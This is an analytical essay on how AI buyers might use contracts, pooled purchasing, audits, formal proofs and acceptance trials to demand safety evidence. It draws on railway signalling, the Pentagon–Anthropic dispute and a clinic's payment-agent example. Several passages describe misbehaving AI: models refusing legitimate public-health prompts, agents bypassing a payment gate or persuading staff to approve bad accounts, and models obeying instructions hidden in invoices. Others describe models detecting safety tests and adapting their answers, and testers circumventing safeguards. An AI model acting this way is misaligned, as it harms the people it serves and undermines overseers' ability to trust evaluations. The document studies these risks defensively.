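| Case | Suitable logic | Local researchers | Few suppliers, large public buyer | Demand from the buyer | Use of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, 1980s and 1990s | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | On major projects |
| British main lines, 2001 to 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Prototypes and trials |
| British main lines, by 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | For automated checks | 20 commercial jobs |
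| Canadian Pacific, from 2010 | Yes | Tools came from Sweden | No | Chose it for its own software | Standard process |
| Airbus, from the 2000s | Partly | Yes | No | None known | Part of its critical software |

The Airbus case shows that formal proof can spread without demand from buyers if it saves the manufacturer enough money. The Canadian Pacific case shows that neither French expertise nor a public buyer is necessary, but it is weaker evidence about demand because the railway was choosing a tool for its own engineers. The Swedish case does not help to separate the explanations, because Sweden had its own tool company and the operators' supposed contract requirements are hard to confirm.

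The change in Britain is the best evidence that demand drives adoption, because the type of interlocking and the structure of the market stayed much the same. After the industry required automated verification, SafeCap went from trials to 20 commercial jobs within about two years, while Siemens's tool, which apparently did not benefit from the requirement, still had no business case. SafeCap had also improved a great deal in the meantime and was easier for engineers to use, so the requirement does not explain all of this growth.

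In France, GEC Alsthom chose B itself, while Matra Transport adopted it because RATP insisted, although both had access to the same researchers. GEC Alsthom already believed in the method and needed no pressure from a customer, but without RATP's demand its competitor Matra might have waited, perhaps for as long as Siemens did in Britain.

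## How much bargaining power buyers of AI systems have

RATP could make Matra Transport change its methods partly because Météor was a large order and Matra had few customers of that size. An AI deployer (an organisation that buys or licenses an AI system and uses it) is usually one of a great many customers for a standard product. It can switch suppliers more easily than a metro operator can, but losing it will hardly affect the supplier. The main exception is the US government, whose defence department used its bargaining power in 2026 to demand fewer restrictions.

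### One large order or many small ones

A supplier will usually accept a customer's condition if refusing would cost it more. In rough terms, it accepts when

q × m > c

where m is the profit it makes from the customer, q is the chance that the customer leaves if refused, and c is the cost of meeting the condition. Suppose a new kind of safety evidence costs €12 million to produce. A metro operator whose order would bring €30 million in profit, and who has a 50% chance of choosing a rival, puts €15 million at risk. The supplier produces the evidence. An AI deployer whose contract brings €800,000 in profit, with the same chance of leaving, puts only €400,000 at risk, and the supplier politely declines.

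These figures are invented, but the gap between the two buyers is realistic. It has little to do with the number of suppliers, which is small in both markets:

| | Metro operator buying CBTC | Typical AI deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading suppliers | Two held an estimated 80% of the world market in 2009 | About five large American developers, plus foreign ones |
| Customers | Few, mostly large | Many, mostly small |
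| Length of commitment | Decades | Often a year or two |
| Product | Adapted to one railway | Much the same for everyone |
| Cost of leaving | Very high after installation | Low for simple uses, high on secure networks |

Some buyers can stop using an AI system in about a week, while no metro could replace its signalling that fast. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The military got six months. A replacement for classified work also needs security clearance, and Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months. Agencies that obey such an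 order in a hurry may lose useful work, so their speed doesn't prove that leaving did little harm.

Before signing a contract, a metro operator has more bargaining power than an AI deployer ever does, but it loses most of that power once it signs. The deployer can negotiate again at every renewal, and perhaps whenever the supplier wants to replace one model with the next.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make a buyer's threat to leave its supplier more credible. The buyer can run such a model on its own computers, test it for as long as it likes and keep the same version. But it then has no supplier to ask for evidence and has to produce its own. Canadian Pacific was in a similar position when it bought proof tools for its own interlocking software.

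### What buyers already put in contracts

The US government's general rules for buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, to stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without consent, and to provide for continued testing and monitoring. A presidential order of July 2025 added that agencies may buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A supplier would find it much harder to demonstrate neutrality than to demonstrate that two routes are never open together, because people disagree about what counts as neutral.

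The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has tried to turn such policies into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March and took its definition of American AI from M-25-22. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) counted six core obligations in the draft, beginning with a duty to disclose every AI system used to perform a contract. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would also have overridden suppliers' commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted.

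GSA published a much milder version of the clause on 17 June. The first draft had given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version drops this and lets contractors keep trade secrets out of the documentation they must supply. The new version also requires the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to correct a failure before terminating a contract for cause, and it caps what a contractor must pay towards removing its system. The narrower clause is mainly about data, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) predicts substantial obligations for contractors that process government data with language models. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk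 and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

European public buyers can use voluntary model contractual clauses that procurement experts drafted with the European Commission's support. The 2025 version for high-risk systems follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act, so the supplier must manage risks, keep logs, provide technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The supplier must also cooperate with audits. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who attaches them without covering those matters elsewhere may have no clear right to refuse a system that doesn't meet the requirements.

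The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, goes furthest in checking what it buys. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. Once installed, the model cannot be changed. Updating it means replacing it completely, and the department tests the replacement too.

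| Terms | What the supplier provides | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense practice | Each new model, for testing | The department and cloud providers | No approval for operational use |
| GSA's June proposal | Documentation, except trade secrets | The contracting agency | Notice, time to correct, then possible termination |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Technical documentation, logs, access for audits | The buyer or its auditor | Whatever the main contract specifies |

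The Pentagon's arrangement is the closest of the three to RATP's, because the buyer has its own testers and can withhold approval. None of the three requires the supplier to show that a particular bad outcome can never happen.

Private companies rarely publish their AI contracts, so it is hard to know what terms the largest buyers have obtained. The best-documented conditions in the commercial market are those that suppliers impose on customers. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, rules out applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The court's order describes one large private buyer that had a contract with Anthropic worth millions of dollars a year and moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model after the president's ban. The buyer clearly could leave, but nothing suggests that it ever used that leverage to demand better evidence.

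### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, one of the world's largest buyers, insisted on a contract term that Anthropic refused. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

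That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into all the department's AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Alternatively, he would treat Claude as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without restrictions.

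Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The president announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed. Hegseth then ordered military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic, and formally designated the company a few days later. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to the company that "we are very close here".

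The government's supporters argue that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping a veto over lawful operations. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions, which would be a serious problem in an actual conflict.

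Anthropic replied that it knew how its own models failed, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also thought existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. The company had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. It could not enforce its restrictions technically, see the department's prompts, or switch off an installed model. Like the environment assumptions behind a railway proof, the restrictions set out the conditions under which the supplier would vouch for its product, and only the buyer could ensure that those conditions held.

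### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it was relying mainly on its lack of trust in the company. The judge noted that the government had never explained why its own pre-deployment tests would miss hidden biases.

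On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered it reasonable after Anthropic's refusal, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. At the hearing in May, one of the judges worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

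Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, but the August ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

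### A customer's power and a government's

The size of the contract explains very little of the pressure on Anthropic. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. The true ratio may be lower, because Anthropic had an obvious reason to estimate high and the department also bought Claude through contractors. But most of the threat clearly came from the government's power over other people's purchases. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

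The district court made the same distinction. It accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, but ruled that the bans were an exercise of sovereign power, not of a customer's power under a contract. RATP had a milder form of this double role on SACEM, which it both bought and certified, but an ordinary AI deployer has only the powers its contract gives it.

Even with both kinds of power, the government did not get the last two restrictions removed, perhaps partly because it needed Claude. Just before the deadline, Wildeford wrote in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Claude was the only frontier AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), some officials believed Anthropic was a big reason America was six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence. But a supplier that refuses a condition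 has to expect that a competitor will accept it. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

This makes the dispute a poor precedent for anyone who hopes to copy RATP. The buyer won most of what it asked for by ordinary negotiation, before it made any threats, which is encouraging for large customers. But Anthropic could easily meet the condition, since it only had to delete some sentences from a contract. Producing new safety evidence would be expensive and might delay a release, so a supplier would have more reason to resist.

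### Buyers who want fewer safeguards

The dispute also illustrates the most serious objection to relying on buyers: they may use their power to make AI less safe. GSA's March draft would have applied a term much like the Pentagon's to civilian purchases. If suppliers compete for large customers by removing safeguards, stronger buyers will make the problem worse.

Some requests for fewer safeguards are harmless. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, although public health staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for that work. A buyer can sensibly ask for both fewer needless refusals and stronger evidence about the dangerous cases.

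A buyer's interest in safety depends largely on who gets hurt when the system fails. If two trains collide, the victims are the operator's own passengers and staff, and the operator must answer for it immediately, so its interest in safety is close to the public's. The people whom the Pentagon might watch or target with an AI system are not its customers and have no part in its negotiations. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is more like a railway, while a company that buys a tool for writing persuasive advertisements is more like the Pentagon. Purchasing power is a reasonable way to protect the people a buyer serves or employs, but outsiders need legal protection because the buyer may gain from the behaviour that harms them.

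### Buying together

Small deployers could gain power by making the same demand together. In the earlier example, the supplier stood to lose €400,000 from one customer and the evidence cost €12 million, so more than 30 such customers would have to ask for it. It may be possible to bring together that many hospitals or banks. Pooling also suits AI better than signalling in one respect, because AI customers often use the same model and the supplier can produce much of the evidence once for all of them.

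For the same reason, a deployer that stays out of the group may benefit anyway, and if every deployer waits for the others, nobody will make the demand. The members also have to agree on what to ask for. A bank and a hospital will probably fear different failures, but they could share a list of general requirements and each add their own.

GSA is the most developed example of pooled buying. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* describes GSA as using government-wide purchasing power. In August 2025, GSA agreed with Anthropic to make Claude available to all three branches of government. One negotiation served many agencies that would have struggled to get special terms alone. This also made the ban easy to carry out. On 27 February, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform, and agencies with no complaint about Claude lost access to it there. Members of a buying pool therefore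 need some protection against misuse by whoever controls it, such as published reasons for excluding a supplier and a right to buy elsewhere.

Insurers could combine buyers' demand without the buyers forming a group. An insurer that covers hundreds of deployers could charge them more, or refuse to cover them, unless their supplier provides certain evidence. It would also care whether the evidence was good, because it would pay the claims. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and a new model may replace the old one before enough losses have accumulated. An insurer can also exclude AI from its policies, which protects the insurer but puts no direct pressure on the supplier.

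Sector bodies may be the most practical route, since they already write common requirements. The British rail industry's requirement for automated verification helped create a market for SafeCap. A medical or banking association could do something similar by publishing one list of required evidence for its members' contracts. Suppliers would soon ignore the list unless enough members refused systems that fell short.

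### Auditors hired by the suppliers

Deployers may soon have some outside evidence without having to bargain for it. In September 2026, within days of the appeals court's decision against Anthropic, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

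*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies have now accepted under the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

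Letting a supplier choose and pay its own auditor is not necessarily a problem, and the European railway standard allows it for independent assessors. But a railway assessor works from a published standard that the supplier did not write, while the AI companies will write their own minimum standards, which are due a month after they hire their auditors. An auditor could therefore find that a company complies perfectly with weak rules.

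The five dated commitments also give customers no right to see what an auditor finds. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the White House, but its customers cannot reject a system or withhold payment because of it. This could change if the White House gives the accord legal force, which it is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

A deployer can ask now for a contract term that gives it the auditor's report on the model it is buying, including the audit's scope and any unresolved findings, and a new report whenever the supplier changes the model. Sharing an existing audit report costs the supplier far less than commissioning an audit for a single customer. This makes c small in the earlier inequality, so even a buyer with a modest contract has a fair chance of getting this term.

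## What safety evidence an AI buyer could require

Suppose a clinic wants to buy an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent is a language model that reads each invoice, compares it with the clinic's orders and sends payment instructions to a bank. The agent could make a mistake, or a criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent send money to the wrong account. The clinic can take the same steps as a railway operator, but it has to judge a neural network as well as ordinary software.

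### What must never happen

An interlocking's safety properties concern routes and points, which its program represents directly. The clinic's most important requirement, that the agent never pays a fraudulent invoice, is much harder to state. Whether an invoice is fraudulent depends on who sent it and what they delivered, which no variable in the program records.

The clinic can state some narrower properties exactly:

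- Payments never total more than €10,000 in a day.
- Money goes only to accounts that the staff have approved.
- No payment leaves after an authorised person has stopped the agent.

A small program between the model and the bank can enforce all three. The model sends its requests to this payment gate, which either forwards them to the bank or refuses them. The clinic should put as much of its protection as it can into the gate, because engineers can prove how the gate will behave. For the model's own behaviour, the clinic will have to rely on trials and, for some things, on the supplier's word.

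### Proving the payment gate

Suppose the gate keeps a running total of the day's payments. It forwards a payment only if the total plus the new amount is at most €10,000, and then adds the amount to the total. The total starts each day at zero, and the gate checks each new total before allowing the payment, so by induction the total never exceeds €10,000. This holds whether the model is working well, making errors or under a criminal's influence.

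The proof assumes that the gate finishes one request before it starts the next. If €6,000 has already been paid out and two requests for €3,000 arrive together, the gate may add each one separately to €6,000 and approve both, bringing the total to €12,000 even if that exceeds the limit. Simultaneous requests caused the same problem on the two crossing routes. The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the bank. If the agent finds a password for the clinic's online banking, it could bypass the gate and exceed the limit, even though the proof is still valid.

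Until recently, few buyers could afford a proof of this kind of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that changes this. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a property of the compiled program, namely that it exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

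The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a separate checker rejects anything invalid, as with PERF's proof logs. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that it therefore does not matter if the AI sometimes produces nonsense.

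The proofs leave out a good deal, though:

- They cover 239 test entry points, so code that none of these tests reaches may still contain bugs.
- They establish that a program does not crash, but not that it gives the right answer.
- They model each program as running a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux.
- They do not cover code that a program loads while it is running, or hardware that misbehaves.

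The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, a processor type that is harder to model but much more widely used.

The restriction to crashes matters more for the clinic, because a gate can exceed the spending limit by paying out €12,000 without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A supplier could truthfully advertise a gate that overspends as "formally verified", so the clinic itself has to add the spending limit to the list of properties.

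AI can also prove that a program serves its purpose, if someone states the purpose precisely. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. A person guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People need to trust only about 26,000 lines, which describe the properties and the behaviour of the processor.

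That proof is also limited, because it covers a small test program for two-person conversations and excludes key generation, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). But the work took four weeks, and a payment gate is far simpler than an encrypted messenger, so a clinic could reasonably ask for a formal proof of the gate.

### Why the model itself is harder

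A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. A proof tool can treat the network as a set of equations with two cases for every unit. A network of 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

SafeCap verifies interlockings with far more states than that, so a large number of states does not by itself rule out a proof. But when a tool checks one property of an interlocking, it can ignore most of the program, while a neural network's output usually depends on nearly all of the network.

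To avoid trying every case, tools calculate upper and lower limits for each unit's output, but these are often too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and the network subtracts one from the other, so the answer is always 0. A tool that uses only each unit's limits calculates a range of −1 to 1, so it cannot prove that the answer is below 0.5. Better tools track how the units are related, but that takes more computing, and the uncertainty tends to grow with every layer.

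In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved several properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could state exactly which advice was acceptable. For networks that recognise images, researchers usually prove narrower properties, such as that slight changes to one particular picture will not change its label.

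Neither kind of proof would help the clinic much. Leading language models are far larger, and there is no known proof that one of them will never take a harmful action. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Faster proof tools alone would not change this, because somebody would still have to define a fraudulent invoice mathematically.

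### "Guaranteed safe AI"

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that requires proofs about much more than a gate. It needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. Before the AI system may act, the verifier must check a proof that the action meets the specification in that model, or at least that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

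This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand or trust the AI system. As with Claude's proofs, people need to trust only the definitions and the checker. The approach could also support claims of far lower failure rates than trials can. Sceptics used to doubt that AI could help with proofs on the necessary scale before it was far more capable than people. That objection weakened in 2026, when AI produced millions of lines of proofs for software in a few weeks.

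The remaining objection is that a proof depends on a model of the world, and even assumptions about trains and track can be subtly wrong. A guarantee that an AI agent will not harm anyone would need assumptions about how people respond to what the agent writes, and nobody knows how to state those reliably. A system allowed to act only when it has a proof might also refuse most useful work, which would tempt the buyer to switch the verifier off.

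Which side is right about a given product depends on how much of the world the proof has to describe. The payment gate is a tiny example of guaranteed safe AI, and it works because the proof only has to describe amounts, accounts and a stop button. A similar guarantee might be feasible for a chemical plant controller, since engineers already have good equations for the plant. A buyer should not expect one soon for a general assistant that advises patients.

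### How many trials an acceptance test needs

The clinic therefore has to test how the model behaves. The calculation is the one for Météor's clean record, with trials in place of hours. If each trial independently ends in a failure with probability p, the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure is the value for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the clinic can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If it makes 20 payments a day, or 7,300 a year, it would have at most about seven wrong payments a year on average, which a clinic could tolerate. A bank that used the same agent for a million payments a day could have up to a thousand wrong ones daily.

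This method cannot practically show that a system meets the low failure rates required on railways. To show that a system fails less than once in 10^8 hours, the upper limit for SIL 4, a buyer would need about 3 × 10^8 hours without a failure, or 34,000 years. An AI buyer could shorten the test by running many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would finish in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. But at a hypothetical price of €1 per hour for each copy, the test would cost €300 million, and the value of its results would still depend on how realistic the trials were.

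A rule that allows no failures can also reject good suppliers. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The clinic could instead run 17,000 trials and allow up to ten failures, which supports the same 0.1% limit and gives the same agent a 76% chance of passing. But staff would need longer to judge the results. At five minutes each, 3,000 trials take 250 hours and 17,000 take about 1,400. Using old invoices whose correct treatment the clinic already knows would save much of that time.

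The contract has to close some loopholes in the arithmetic:

| What happens | Effect |
|---|---|
| The supplier submits 20 slightly different versions, each with a failure rate of 0.1% | Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials, so the chance that at least one passes is 64% |
| The 3,000 trials are small variations on 30 invoices | If the variations add no information, the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1% |
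| The trials contain only honest invoices | The result says almost nothing about fraud |

The clinic should therefore count every attempt, choose varied cases and include attacks. But criminals search for whatever works and then repeat it, so even a varied set of attacks is not a random sample of what they will try. A model that fails once in a million random trials can fail every time for someone who has found the right words. In December 2025 the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. In one comparison, the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, which is a big improvement but still not much work for a thief.

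### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a train, an AI model might behave differently when someone is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

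The 96% undermines the calculation above, which assumes that the model fails as often in trials as in real use. It does not show that the results were wrong, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving better as a result. If the same share applied to the clinic's 3,000 trials, the model would have considered the possibility in all but 120 of them. If the clinic trusted only those 120, its upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%, or about 180 wrong payments a year. This is the pessimistic extreme, though even 120 may be too many, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

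More trials of the same kind do not solve this, but more realistic ones may help, because inconsistent data can reveal a test to the model. The clinic is better placed to run realistic trials than AISI or the supplier, since it has real invoices, orders and a payment system. It can let the agent process each day's invoices while the staff decide separately what to pay, then compare the results. This leaves fewer signs of a test, although the agent might detect that its payments never go through.

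### Access and outside checks

RATP's assessors had to translate suppliers' source code before they could use PERF. The clinic may not need the gate's source code, because both Claude's library proofs and the Signal proof concern compiled programs. A supplier could deliver the compiled gate with its specification and proof, and keep the source code secret. The clinic or a consultant would rerun the proof checker. This works best if the gate runs on the clinic's own computers, because the clinic cannot easily tell whether the supplier's computers are running the program that the proof covers.

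The clinic needs a fixed version of the model, enough access to run the trials, and a complete log of requests and payments. It does not need the model's weights, which most leading developers would refuse to give a small customer.

A proof can be valid and still be about the wrong thing, so an outside expert is most useful on the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned more or less the model from the research paper that etcd's design is based on. That model passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. In another study, 89.5% of AI-written statements were formally acceptable, but only 60.5% captured the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that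 experts are needed, but these results come from other researchers.

In one of their examples, someone asked an AI tool to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A gate's proof could go wrong in the same way if its assumptions contradicted each other. The clinic can guard against this by asking the supplier for an example of a normal day's payments that satisfies every assumption, which the supplier cannot produce if the assumptions are impossible.

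The clinic can also ask its expert to plant errors. Google DeepMind's team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the Signal program and proved that each one violated a security property. For the gate, the expert could delete the comparison with €10,000 and check that the proof fails, because a proof that still succeeds doesn't cover the limit.

Outside reviews are worth paying for even when the supplier is competent and honest. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and another company had formally verified the core components of one of its products. Gunton later reviewed that work on an Ethereum Foundation website and found that it had established strong properties for certain parts, but also described known limitations and other, recently discovered gaps. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified"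 and to specify which properties of which program they have proved. A buyer can require that wording in a contract at no cost.

### Acceptance, and the next model

The clinic could accept the agent in stages. It would first rerun the proof checker and the trials, then let the agent propose payments for a month while staff still make them, and then let it pay small amounts. London Underground extended automatic driving on the Central line in a similar way. The contract should let the clinic refuse the agent at any stage and get its money back, though a small buyer may only get such a term by joining with other buyers.

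If the supplier changes the model, the proof about the gate still holds as long as the gate stays the same, because it covers every request that any model could send. The clinic has to start the trials again from zero, however, because the new model may fail on invoices that the old one handled correctly, even if it does better on average. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the clinic has to run 18,000 trials a year. It also needs new cases each time, in case the supplier has used the old ones for training.

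A more capable model can also make the gate's assumptions less likely to hold. The second property relies on staff to approve accounts carefully. An agent that writes very persuasive messages might talk an employee into approving a bad account, and the gate would then forward the money while working as specified.

### A sample requirement

A short version of the clinic's requirement might look like this:

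| Requirement | Evidence | How a supplier could comply and miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gate shall not release more than €10,000 in any calendar day. | Provable | The agent pays €10,000 just before midnight and another €10,000 just after. |
| 2. The gate shall pay only accounts on the approved list. | Provable | The agent can add accounts to the list. |
| 3. After an authorised person presses stop, the gate shall release no payment. | Provable | The agent has already scheduled a month of payments at the bank. |
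| 4. In 3,000 trials on invoices the clinic chooses, the agent shall pay none that it should reject. | Testable | The agent refers every invoice to the staff and pays nothing. |
| 5. The agent shall not obey instructions hidden in invoices. | Testable, but only for attacks that someone tries | The supplier trains the model on the testers' list of attacks. |
| 6. The agent shall behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. | Mostly trust | The supplier trains the model not to mention its suspicions. |
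| 7. The supplier shall announce every change to the model in advance. | Trust | The supplier rewrites the model's standing instructions and does not count this as a change to the model. |

Better wording fixes some of these problems. Line 1 should limit payments in any 24-hour period, which makes the gate slightly more complicated because it has to record when it made each payment. Line 2 should allow only named staff to change the list, through a system that the agent cannot use. Line 3 should forbid the gate from forwarding future-dated payments. Line 4 should set a minimum share of valid invoices that the agent must pay, just as an operator has to test that its trains can still run. Line 7 should cover instructions and tools as well as the model.

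Lines 5 and 6 have no such fix. A secret set of attacks makes line 5 harder to cheat, but nobody can list the attacks that criminals have yet to invent. For line 6, the clinic can compare the agent's behaviour in trials with its behaviour in daily use, but only after the clinic has started using the agent.

Adding provable requirements does not always help as much as it seems to. The clinic might require that the gate never pay the same invoice number twice, and a supplier could easily prove this. But the gate gets the number from the model. If the model reads a zero as the letter O the second time, the gate treats the invoice as a new one and pays it again. The clinic would do better to have the gate take the number from the clinic's own order system, where the model cannot alter it.

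The proved lines also limit the damage when a line that rests on trust fails. If the staff check all payments every morning, a corrected line 1 limits the clinic's loss to €10,000 before somebody can notice. The clinic can start with a limit of €1,000 and raise it as the agent builds a record on real invoices.
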